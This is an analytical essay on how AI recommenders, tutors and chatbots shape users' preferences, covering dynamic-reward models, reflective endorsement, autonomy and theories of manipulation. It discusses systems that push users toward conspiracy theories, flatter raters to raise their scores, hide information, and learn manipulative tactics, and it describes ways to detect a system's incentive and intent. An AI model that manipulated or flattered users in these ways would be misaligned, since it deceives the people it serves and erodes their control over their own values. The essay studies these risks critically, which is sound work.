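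Kanwal and Tran would allow some influence but cap it. At each step, they measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and those expected under a baseline. The sum of the gaps over all steps must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ<sub>max</sub>. They do not specify a value for either limit and have not tested the scheme on real or simulated users.

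One problem with a fixed budget for the total gap is that it rules out any lasting change, good or bad, if we count for long enough. Suppose a tutor raises Maya's interest in foreign films 2 points above the baseline on the first evening, and it stays there. After 50 evenings the gaps add up to 100, although her interest hasn't changed since the first. If the budget is 100, the tutor must now undo its own effect.

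Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to slow change, but it only caps the size of the gap, so a system could still open the largest permitted gap in one evening. A limit on speed would have to cap how much the gap grows at each step.

Their formula also compares expected values, which can hide large changes. If a feed were equally likely to push a user to the political left or right by the same amount, her expected position would not change and the gap would be zero. The 2024 definition counts this as influence because it compares the probability of each outcome, not just the average outcome.

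### The same distance in either direction

Maya's feed and her language tutor have each changed how she spends her time by 40 minutes, so a cap on the size of the change must allow both or forbid both. A more refined measure won't help. Suppose we measured changes in her preferences instead. The feed has given her a taste for short videos and the tutor a taste for foreign grammar, and we could make either change look larger by choosing different units.

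*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that chooses the order of math exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. Declaring students' beliefs delicate would remove the software's incentive to teach. People can also consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. A penalty on distance would then work against that request.

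A small distance isn't reassuring either. Suppose a compulsive gambler would keep gambling without his AI assistant. The distance is zero if the assistant finds him new casinos and he gambles as much as he would have anyway, but large if it persuades him to stop. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing against no intervention is inadequate when a person's course already involves harm such as addiction, and that a system may then have to intervene to preserve that person's agency.

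If we tried to fix the measure by penalizing only changes for the worse, someone would have to decide which changes those are. Measuring distance was appealing because it let us put off that decision.

### Which course is a person's own?

We could compare people with how they were at the start, which avoids having to simulate how they would have lived without the system. Carroll and colleagues reject this baseline in the 2023 paper because people change without manipulation and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. The baseline can also miss both influence and harm. If a feed keeps alive a taste that a boy would have outgrown, he seems not to have changed. Comparing him with how he would have developed without the feed would reveal its influence.

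But a natural course may not be a good one. The same paper points out that, without the system, users might have become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarized. A recommender that kept them exactly on that course would score perfectly on this measure.

The phrase "without the system" is also unclear. For a recommender, it could mean random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Maya might read novels or go to bed if there were no platform, while random videos might bore her into closing the app after ten minutes. A simulation that gives every recommender the same number of steps would have her keep watching.

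Another problem is that the records used to reconstruct her natural course come from people who had already used earlier recommenders. If those recommenders pushed their preferences to an extreme, a forecast that starts from today would treat the extreme as normal. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a second network that estimates, from a user's later choices, what she liked when she first arrived. The researchers can then simulate how her preferences would have changed from that point with a different recommender. The estimate goes back only to her first day on the platform, and she may already have spent years on another one.

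### When everyone uses the technology

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by giving a system to some people at random and comparing them with the rest. But such a trial needs people who don't use the system, and they are becoming harder to find.

The evaluation group METR (2026) ran into this while measuring how AI tools affect the speed of software developers. Significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR believes this probably made its estimate of the speedup too low, which would happen if the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse. People who agree to work without AI may still use it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its group without AI assistance used AI anyway.

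Others come across AI without meaning to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI writes some of what people read online. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that effects can spill over within teams and classes. Spillover may also happen among friends. If Maya deletes her feed but everyone she knows keeps theirs, she will still hear about the videos at lunch, so her preferences will not be those of someone in a world without feeds.

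Most of these studies measured how well people perform tasks, but a trial of what people want needs an unexposed group just as much. That group may have to stay unexposed for longer, since tastes can take months or years to form.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need such a group. Many AI systems choose their output partly at random. A platform can record what it showed a user, something else it might have shown her, and how likely each was relative to the other. With enough of these records, researchers can estimate the effect of showing one thing instead of the other, as if ordinary use consisted of many small experiments. Because the baseline is a different output from the same system, the method could show whether a gossip video keeps Maya scrolling longer than a cooking video would, but not how she would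 spend her evenings if she had never had a feed.

That comparison is enough for many decisions. A company choosing between two recommenders needs to know how differently they would affect users, but it doesn't need to know what people would be like without recommenders. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved users more than twice as far from their natural course as the short-sighted one did. With real users, a gap like that would be a good reason to delay the release and find out who had moved, and toward what. The company could start by asking the users who had moved furthest what they think of the change.

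## Endorsement on reflection, and which self does the endorsing

Suppose a year of using a feed has given Maya a taste for celebrity gossip. We can ask her whether she is glad of it, once she has the facts, time to think and no pressure to approve. This criterion, endorsement on reflection, lets people judge their own lives, so it appeals to those who don't want to leave that to experts. Its main weakness is that the feed may have changed the person who answers.

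### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its modern form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about their first-order ones, such as wishing they didn't want a cigarette. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts, one who hates his craving and wishes he didn't have it, and another who is content to have it. Both take the drug, but only the first acts on a desire he rejects. Likewise, two people may each scroll for 90 minutes a night, and one of them may wish she didn't want to.

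Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and either accept them or try to change them, provided nobody has manipulated the reflection itself. Gary Watson's 1975 objection to Frankfurt helps explain why that proviso is needed. Watson argued that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have special authority. If a feed can give Maya a taste for gossip, a friendly chatbot might make her content to have it.

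### Advice from a better-informed self

People sometimes endorse a desire only because they have their facts wrong. Ideal-advisor theories are therefore based on what a person would want if she were better informed. In 1979, Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels unwell and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

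Railton asks what the informed self would want for the ordinary self, in the ordinary self's position, rather than what the informed self would want for himself. An informed self who knew everything about Lisbon would have no use for a guidebook, but he would want his ordinary self to have one when visiting as a tourist.

An advisor like this could help us judge Alice's case, because a fully informed Alice would know whether the health worries her assistant soothed away were justified.

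David Sobel argued in 1994 that no advisor could know enough to compare a person's possible lives properly. She would need to know what each life is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. One of his examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. An advisor who remembers several other lives can't also experience that life as that person does. Sobel added that an advisor so superior to us might see our ordinary lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, which makes her a doubtful source of advice.

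Reflection can also create the preference it was supposed to uncover. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites research showing that, in unfamiliar situations, people often form their preferences while they think. If so, there may be no answer to what Maya would endorse until we specify which facts she hears and in what order.

### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein brought a version of the criterion into public policy. They defend nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented without removing any of them, such as putting the healthy dishes at the top of a menu. They say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves." Pettigrew (2023) spells out this test in *Nudging for changing selves*. A nudge is legitimate if the person, after being nudged, would assent to it if she had all the evidence,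 as much time as she needed, unlimited powers of calculation and no irrational habits of thought.

Nobody can create those conditions, so in this form the test is hypothetical, and whoever designs the nudge has to guess the answer. To put the question to real people, we have to make several decisions.

We must first decide whether we are asking people to endorse their choice or the influence that led to it. An employee may be glad that she saved for a pension but resent the trick that got her to do it. Pettigrew notes that if we ask only about the choice, we may approve of nudging people who would rather make their own mistakes, so we should ask whether they are glad to have been nudged.

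We also need a standard of good reasoning. In one of Pettigrew's examples, an employee pays £140 a month into her pension, and her employer could nudge her to pay £200. She cares so much more about this year than about her old age that she would rather keep the £60. She approves of the nudge if we treat this preference as a bias and imagine her without it, but not if we treat it as her own view of her life. Experts disagree about which is right, so two careful testers could reach opposite verdicts. Franklin and colleagues point out that even requiring calm, informed reflection expresses a preference about which preferences to trust, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

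Whether someone endorses a change can also depend on when she is asked. If she consents beforehand, the system hasn't yet changed her, but she may have little idea of what she is agreeing to. A student may curse a tutoring program during exams and praise it a year later. But later approval isn't always a better guide. Pettigrew observes that if approval at retirement were enough, we could nudge people into almost any sacrifice that benefits their older selves, however unreasonable it is now. A single answer may also be a fluke. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates changes in people's moral preferences that come from real rethinking, which an AI should follow, from random variation, which it should not.

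Finally, we have to decide whose influence the person must be free of while she reflects. A company is a poor judge of whether its users like what its app has done to them if it asks them inside the app. Even a neutral questioner affects the answer through wording. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds are identical.

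*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, applies the test of endorsement on reflection by listing signs that a conversation has distorted a user's values instead of helping to develop them. The user may later say that the AI talked her into a moral position, or resent having deferred to it. These signs are good reasons to suspect distortion, but a user whom the chatbot has completely won over shows none of them, so a count based on regret will miss the cases where the chatbot's influence was most successful.

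### When the influence changes the judge

L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised the general problem in 2019. Pettigrew illustrates it with a man who wants to remain child-free. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he is now glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though the government pushed him toward a goal he didn't have, knowing he would acquire it along the way.

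The reasoning here resembles what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. That can be a good reason to leave the sofa and go for a run. It is a bad reason in the case of Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. She should wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the child she has, won't wish for a different one, and so will be glad she didn't wait.

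A natural fix is to ask people before and after the nudge, and accept it only if they approve both times. The government's nudge and Deborah's haste fail this test, but so does anything people come to value only by going through it, like piano lessons for a child who would rather play football. When the two answers disagree, we need a reason to trust one of them.

### A decision model in which the ratings change

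In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this disagreement. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has four parts:

- a set of states *S*, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions *A*;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), a number for how good that step was.

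"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over *H* steps.

In an ordinary Markov Decision Process, the reward function *R* never changes. A *Dynamic Reward* Markov Decision Process adds a set Θ of states of mind the person could be in. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the system's action can affect the next θ as well as the next *s*. Different selves can then rate the same step differently, so "highest total reward" is undefined until we say whose ratings to add up.

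Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system stops, he goes back to his old self. These are his ratings for each step:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If we add up how Bob feels at each moment, inaction scores 10*H* over *H* steps. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 at the first step, when he is still himself, and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Inaction scores higher over two steps (20 against 0) but lower over three (30 against 100). A system that maximizes this total over three steps will therefore convert him against his wishes.

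No policy is best by both Bobs' ratings, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*. Letting the present Bob object more strongly the longer the conversion would last would not settle the matter in his favor, because the other Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could keep raising their ratings forever.

Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's. She is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired, but once energized she rates it at 100 and says the trainer should nudge her even when she is too tired to want it. Many people would side with the changed Diana and against the changed Bob, so no rule based only on the ratings can match their judgment in both cases.

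A third example, adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, is about a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each step of it at −10.

### Eight answers to the question of whose ratings count

The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared differ in whose ratings they count. The table shows what a system would do under each one if Bob starts as his present self and there are at least three steps.

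| Objective | Whose ratings count | Convert Bob? | Make Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His self at each step | Yes | No |
| Final | His self at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial | His self at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural-shift | The selves he would have had without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | His self at each step, but the system must not alter how he changes | No | No |
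| Myopic | His present self, for the present step only | No | Yes |
| Privileged | One self that the developer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Pareto-unambiguous | Every self he could become | No | No |

The real-time objective permits any influence that adds more to later satisfaction than it takes away at first. Recommenders trained for long-run engagement come close to this objective, since they count each click as the user makes it. It can even override a preference that both selves share. In another of the paper's examples, a person's first self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the second self rates them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but the second self rates both options higher, so over three steps a system scores 45 by creating that self and 15 by leaving the person alone. Adding up the ratings assumes that one self's 20 means as much as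 another's, which nobody knows how to check.

Under the final objective, the system can choose which version of the person will judge it. It converts Bob even if there is only one step. It keeps Derek writing poetry until the last moment and then lets him stop, so that he ends with his old ambition and looks back fondly on years he hated. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters score a reply after it has affected them. That gives the system an incentive to flatter them or hide information.

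Letting the initial self decide prevents Bob's conversion, but it also prevents honest changes of mind. In the paper, Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his first ratings would go on encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would work to keep him one. Asking him again every month wouldn't help, because he would say he wanted to stay as he was. Derek ends up in a life he dislikes because his original wish still decides the matter, though he no longer has it.

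The natural-shift objective allows for growing up, but not for growth that depends on the system. It doesn't protect Derek either, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone, and so the system acts on it. The constrained objective does protect him, but only by banning all influence on his preferences, which usually leaves a system idle.

A myopic system can't plan to change what someone wants for the sake of a later reward, but it can still do harm that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets the click but leaves the reader disillusioned afterward. A system would still show it under the myopic objective, and also under the initial and natural-shift objectives, which leave out the disillusioned reader's judgment.

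A developer who lets one self's endorsement decide can get any single case right by choosing the right self, the present Bob in his case and the energized Diana in hers. But the method works only as well as the choice, and for a social media feed someone would have to choose a self for every hobby, holiday and political party. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one candidate, the person we would be if we knew more and thought faster, but nobody can become that person, so we can't ask what they would endorse.

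### Why giving every self a veto permits so little

The last objective is the only one of the eight designed to allow influence, but only when all of a person's selves agree that it helps. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ in Θ,

where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward by the ratings of self θ and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Economists call this Pareto efficiency, hence the name.

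The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future Taylor prefers the career they chose, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck would be worst. So the assistant may encourage either career.

Bob's case shows how easily the rule can exclude every alternative to inaction. Over three steps, the present Bob gives inaction a total of 30. If the system shows him conspiracy theories even once, the total falls to −80, so he vetoes showing them. That result is welcome, but the same rule lets tired Diana veto the trainer. It also lets a compulsive gambler veto an assistant that would help him quit, and a depressed man who sees no point in treatment veto a therapy chatbot.

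Two features of the rule make this common. Every policy is compared with inaction, so inaction needs nobody's approval, however badly the person is doing. And Θ includes every self that some policy could bring about, so a system that can change people in more ways needs the approval of more selves. Kanwal and Tran object that this kind of robustness becomes trivial unless we add a way to evaluate changes in preference. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

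### Choosing on behalf of someone you will become

Philosophers encountered this problem in people's decisions about their own lives long before anyone modeled it for AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both.

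Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a humane vampire, one that drinks only the blood of farmed animals. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), all your friends and relatives have already accepted and tell you it is the best thing ever, but they are all judging it as vampires. If an app's long-term users all love it, that is the same sort of evidence, with the extra problem that those who hated it have left.

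In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein argue that for such decisions the test can fail to give a single answer, because people may be happy with their choice either way. Someone may come to love farm life if she moves to a farm, or city life if she stays in the city. If an assistant could persuade her to do either, we couldn't tell from her later approval which advice it should have given.

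Krister Bykvist proposed in 2006 that when we make a decision, we should consider how each of the people we might become would evaluate the outcomes. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can trust those future selves, which is doubtful if someone has manipulated us into becoming them.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a summary of his book, Pettigrew writes that when he decides whether to adopt, he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values and choose the option with the highest weighted average of their ratings. Suppose, using invented figures, that the child-free man rates a child-free life at 10 and parenthood at 4, and that as a parent he would rate parenthood at 14. If he never adopts, his later self still rates his life at 10. With equal weights, adoption scores 9 and remaining child-free scores 10. If his later self gets three-quarters of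 the weight, adoption scores 11.5 and remaining child-free still scores 10.

Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it, judging by these weighted ratings rather than only by their values at the moment. This is less rigid than a veto, because someone can accept a nudge toward something he doesn't yet value if he already cares what his later self will think. We could also give little weight to a self produced by manipulation, but we would have to identify such selves before adding up the weighted ratings. Carroll and colleagues also question whether the weights can be kept separate from the ratings, since Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

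Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) discusses something the ratings leave out, the work a person does to change herself. A man who does not yet love classical music may take a music class because he senses that the music has something worth loving and wants to learn to hear it. Callard argues that this can be rational, even though he will fully understand his reasons only at the end. A language learner who struggles to read her first novel is in the same position, but most people who acquire a taste for celebrity gossip from a feed are not, because they never set out to appreciate it.

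### Learning to like what is within reach

Sometimes people endorse a life because they have given up on a better one. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to or noticing the change, unlike a person who deliberately trains herself to want less.

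Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people who live with serious injustice. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes poor women in India who had come to see abuse or unequal pay as just how things were. She argues that their acceptance doesn't make these conditions good. She judges the conditions by a list of what every person should be able to do and be, such as being healthy and having control over her surroundings. The list is a strong reply to a test based on approval, but using it means giving up the idea that people have the last word on their own lives.

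Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. A woman who will never be a concert pianist and comes to prefer teaching children to play hasn't deceived herself, and it would be cruel to tell her that her contentment is suspect. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection.

He seems right that adaptation is often healthy. But a lonely man who has given up on making friends might come to prefer a chatbot's company, and he might endorse that preference too. If he approves because he has given up, we can't use his approval to show that giving up did him no harm. It would help to know whether he still endorses the preference after a few months in which he had a real chance of making friends.

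### Preferences about preferences, and about how they change

Another solution would be to rely on a person's meta-preferences, her preferences about which preferences to have. Alice expressed one when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Franklin and colleagues think any ethics of preference change must include meta-preferences, but they warn that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also identify *preference-change preferences*, which are about how a preference is changed. Someone may be happy to learn to like vegetables, but not by hypnosis.

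According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George proposed in 2001 to judge people's welfare by their second-order preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. Most changes affect first-order preferences, so second-order preferences provide a fixed standard as long as they don't change too. This seems promising for many everyday cases. If Maya's taste for gossip grows while she still wishes the taste were weaker, her wish is a clear complaint that the feed hasn't influenced. We lose that standard if the feed also persuades her that it's snobbish to want more from an evening.

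Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do. Their *reflective endorsement* constraint is

*D*<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>refl</sub>,

where τ is the whole history of the interaction, θ<sub>*T*</sub> is the person's preferences at its end and ε<sub>refl</sub> is the most regret we are willing to tolerate. *D*<sub>refl</sub> is high if, looking back, she would prefer some readily available change to what happened. The constraint rules out a system that pleases her every day and leaves her sorry at the end of the year.

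But it relies only on the final self's judgment, so it has the same weakness as the final objective. Bob has no regrets after his conversion, and neither does Alice once she is content with her diet. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could ask over a longer period instead, but if a conversion lasts, that only means asking the converted person more often.

Some of their other constraints would help. One forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That would protect Bob from false conspiracy theories, but it wouldn't protect Maya from a taste for accurate gossip. Another limits the conflict between a person's urges, goals and values. A system could meet this constraint by helping Maya live up to her values, or by lowering her values until they fit her urges.

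In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann judges a change in values by how it happens rather than by whether the person endorses it. Ammann calls a change illegitimate if it seriously impedes the person's ability to determine its course for herself and correct it along the way. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and listens until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Finley watches whatever videos a recommender offers and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, although they end up with the same taste. Finley's is somewhere in between. An assistant might also narrow its user's tastes to burgers and fries because someone who always orders the same meal is easier to please.

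*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from fulfilling a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision.

This approach avoids part of the circularity, because we can judge Elsa's case without asking whether she likes jazz now or deciding whether jazz is worth liking. But the ability to turn back is of little use to someone who no longer wants to, and a very persuasive system could leave people free to reverse any change because none of them would want to. Alice's case raises the opposite difficulty. She deliberately gave up some of her ability to change course by asking her assistant to refuse her future requests, and that seems a legitimate thing to want.

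### Maya's two changes

Suppose that before Maya installed the tutor, she wanted to learn the language and to be someone who practices in the evenings. A year later she is glad of the change and of how it came about. Her earlier self, her later self and her meta-preference all agree, so we don't have to decide which has authority. We should still check that the tutor hasn't won her approval with flattery. For example, we could show her the result of an independent language test and ask again whether she is glad of the change. Requiring the consent of every possible version of Maya would be too strict, since one of them may dislike grammar too much to agree.

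The feed is harder to judge. If Maya never wanted to scroll for 90 minutes and now wishes she could stop, her earlier and present selves both reject the change, so it clearly fails the criterion. But if the earlier Maya would have been dismayed and the present one is content, she is in either Bob's position or Diana's, and we can't tell which from her ratings alone.

We can at least improve the conditions in which she answers. She could leave the feed for a month, look at a record of how she spent her evenings and what she gave up for the feed, and learn how the software chose her videos. Someone with no stake in the answer should then ask her whether she likes the gossip and whether she is glad that the feed gave her the taste for it. If she still approves, we have some reason to believe her, and if she doesn't, her earlier approval depended on habit or on not knowing. Even if she still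 approves, the feed may have given her this taste by getting around her judgment, and she may not be able to tell whether it did.

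## Autonomy: whether the influence works through the person's own judgment

Under the autonomy criterion, we judge how Maya came to like gossip, not whether gossip is good for her or whether she is now glad she likes it. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasoning, so to decide whether the feed bypassed her judgment, we need to know what makes a value someone's own and how manipulation differs from persuasion.

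### What makes a value someone's own

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a case meant to show that whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she came to have them. Ann and Beth are philosophers. Ann works long hours because of values she developed herself over the years, while Beth prefers a more relaxed life. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight. The next morning the two women have the same values and approve of them equally on reflection. But Beth's values aren't her own in the way that Ann's are, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mind, and she can't get rid of the new values. If Mele is right, we can't tell whether Maya's taste is her own just by examining her present attitudes.

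In 1991, John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. She must also have been able to reflect properly, unimpaired by such things as hypnosis or self-deception. The test doesn't require people to choose everything that shapes them, which would be impossible, since nobody chooses her parents or her first language. To apply it to Maya, we could review the record of her year with her and ask when, if ever, she would have objected. But a feed may change someone's taste so slowly that she would find nothing to object to on any single evening.

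Some people have learned not to object. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) recalls Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she was brought up to. Defenders of relational accounts respond that autonomy depends on a person's relationships and social position as well as on her mind. Catriona Mackenzie holds that a person also needs the freedom and opportunity to act on her decisions, and must see herself as entitled to make them. Marina Oshana denies that anyone under another person's control is autonomous, however content she is. That seems too strict, because it would rule out a nun who has thought hard about her vow of obedience. It is easier to accept that relationships can strengthen or weaken the self-trust people need to make decisions. An AI assistant that someone consults before every small choice could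 weaken that self-trust without deceiving her.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person also needs an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can only choose things like whether to eat now or later, and a woman hunted by a fierce animal on a small island, whose every decision is about staying alive. Both may reason well, and nobody has manipulated them, but neither leads an autonomous life. Software can also narrow people's options without affecting how they reason. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that a search engine in effect determines which options its users have, so it could steer people who depend on it by leaving results out.

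Graff combines parts of these accounts into two conditions. An autonomous person must be able to act on good reasons, meaning facts that really count in favor of what she does. Her decisions must also fit her commitments and longer-term plans often enough. In Graff's main example, a woman has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A social media site has found that users like her click on concert advertisements after seeing photos of their friends at parties, especially in the evening. The site shows her such photos, she starts to feel that her life is dull, and she buys two tickets. She may have a good reason to go to the concert, and missing one evening of French hardly matters. But if this happens week after week, the way she spends her evenings no longer follows from anything she set out to do.

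### What manipulators do wrong

Accounts of manipulation differ on what makes it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an especially influential account comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition correctly covers an image that flashes past too quickly for anyone to notice. But when an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, buyers may know why and still find themselves wanting the house. The definition excludes this case because the influence isn't hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, uses this example and adds a moral objection. If manipulation ends once the target notices it, the obvious remedy is to train people to notice, which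 shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Hypnosis is a clear case if it works as well as it does in films. But it is hard to say how much reason must be bypassed. If reason must play no part, a guilt trip isn't manipulation, because the target still thinks about what to do. If any influence other than rational argument counts, a public campaign that shows a bloody car crash manipulates people into not texting while driving, and a trustworthy friend manipulates us when we accept their word without deliberating.

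Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and making him jealous without cause. Noggle's definition also covers manipulation by telling the truth. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but hearing about them makes you more afraid than the danger warrants.

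Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation has trouble with a teenager who nags for a new phone until her father gives in. The father believes nothing false and feels nothing inappropriate; he is just tired of hearing about it. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover people who act against their own better judgment. This change may apply to some worn-down parents, but others could reasonably decide that ending the nagging is worth buying the phone.

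If manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, it is easy to explain why nagging counts. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug. She could refuse, but it would be awkward. The pressure account doesn't cover a website that uses a bright banner to draw attention away from its cheapest ticket, because the customer is under no pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation. We could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but that wouldn't tell us what the two have in common.

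Klenk's answer is that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They want the influence to work and don't choose their method in order to show the other person reasons. This covers both the estate agent and the teenager. It also covers a shop owner whose software tests many versions of a web page and adopts whichever sells most. The winning version may make subscriptions easy to start and hard to cancel, even though the owner never meant to trap anyone. But the criterion also seems to cover a candidate who wears a good suit to an interview to make a good impression, which few people would call manipulation. Klenk acknowledges a larger risk, that all generative AI may count as manipulative, because a system trained only to predict text doesn't choose its words to reveal reasons, even when it correctly explains how to boil an egg.

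Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition because every one has counterexamples. Shlomo Cohen argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Graff doubts that anyone can find criteria that fit every case of wrongful online influence and no innocent ones, and offers warning signs instead. These signs can help identify which systems to investigate, but a regulator would still have to decide each case.

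### When the influencer is software

In a second version of Graff's concert example, the woman is in the same insecure mood, but a friend happens to message her about the concert, and she says yes because she feels her life is dull. Her reasoning is as poor as before, yet the friend hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know about her mood and wasn't using it. We normally tell such cases apart by the intentions of whoever is doing the influencing, but with a feed, it isn't clear whose intentions those would be. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions at all, every employee may honestly deny having intended the effect, and few people would attribute intentions to the algorithm.

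One solution, proposed by Pepp and colleagues in 2022, is to count an influence as manipulation only if it occurs partly *because* it tends to have that effect on people. The friend would have sent his message whatever the woman's mood, but the site shows her party photos because they lead users like her to click. Graff thinks this is on the right track but hard to apply, since nobody can fully explain why a large neural network chose a particular post. Graff would therefore hold companies responsible for negligence. On this view, online influence is wrongful if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could have refrained from it, unless other considerations outweigh this. Similarly, a landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos is at fault even if we can't show that it caused any particular tenant's cancer.

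Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. To look for one, designers can draw a diagram of causes and effects and check whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. A feed rewarded for a month's viewing time has such a path, because users who come to like gossip may be easier to keep watching. But a system may never learn to act on its incentives, and an untrained one could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Checking only what a system is rewarded for can also miss manipulation, because a language model rewarded for predicting text may learn manipulative tactics that people use in the text.

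The researchers say a system has *intent* if we can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective, but they don't claim that it has a mind. One promising test is to change the circumstances so that a behavior stops working, and see what the system does. If a feed drops gossip as soon as gossip no longer keeps people watching, and switches to something that does, the gossip was probably intentional. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it to require. If we ignore intent, though, a system that tries actions at random counts as a manipulator after a single covert and harmful one.

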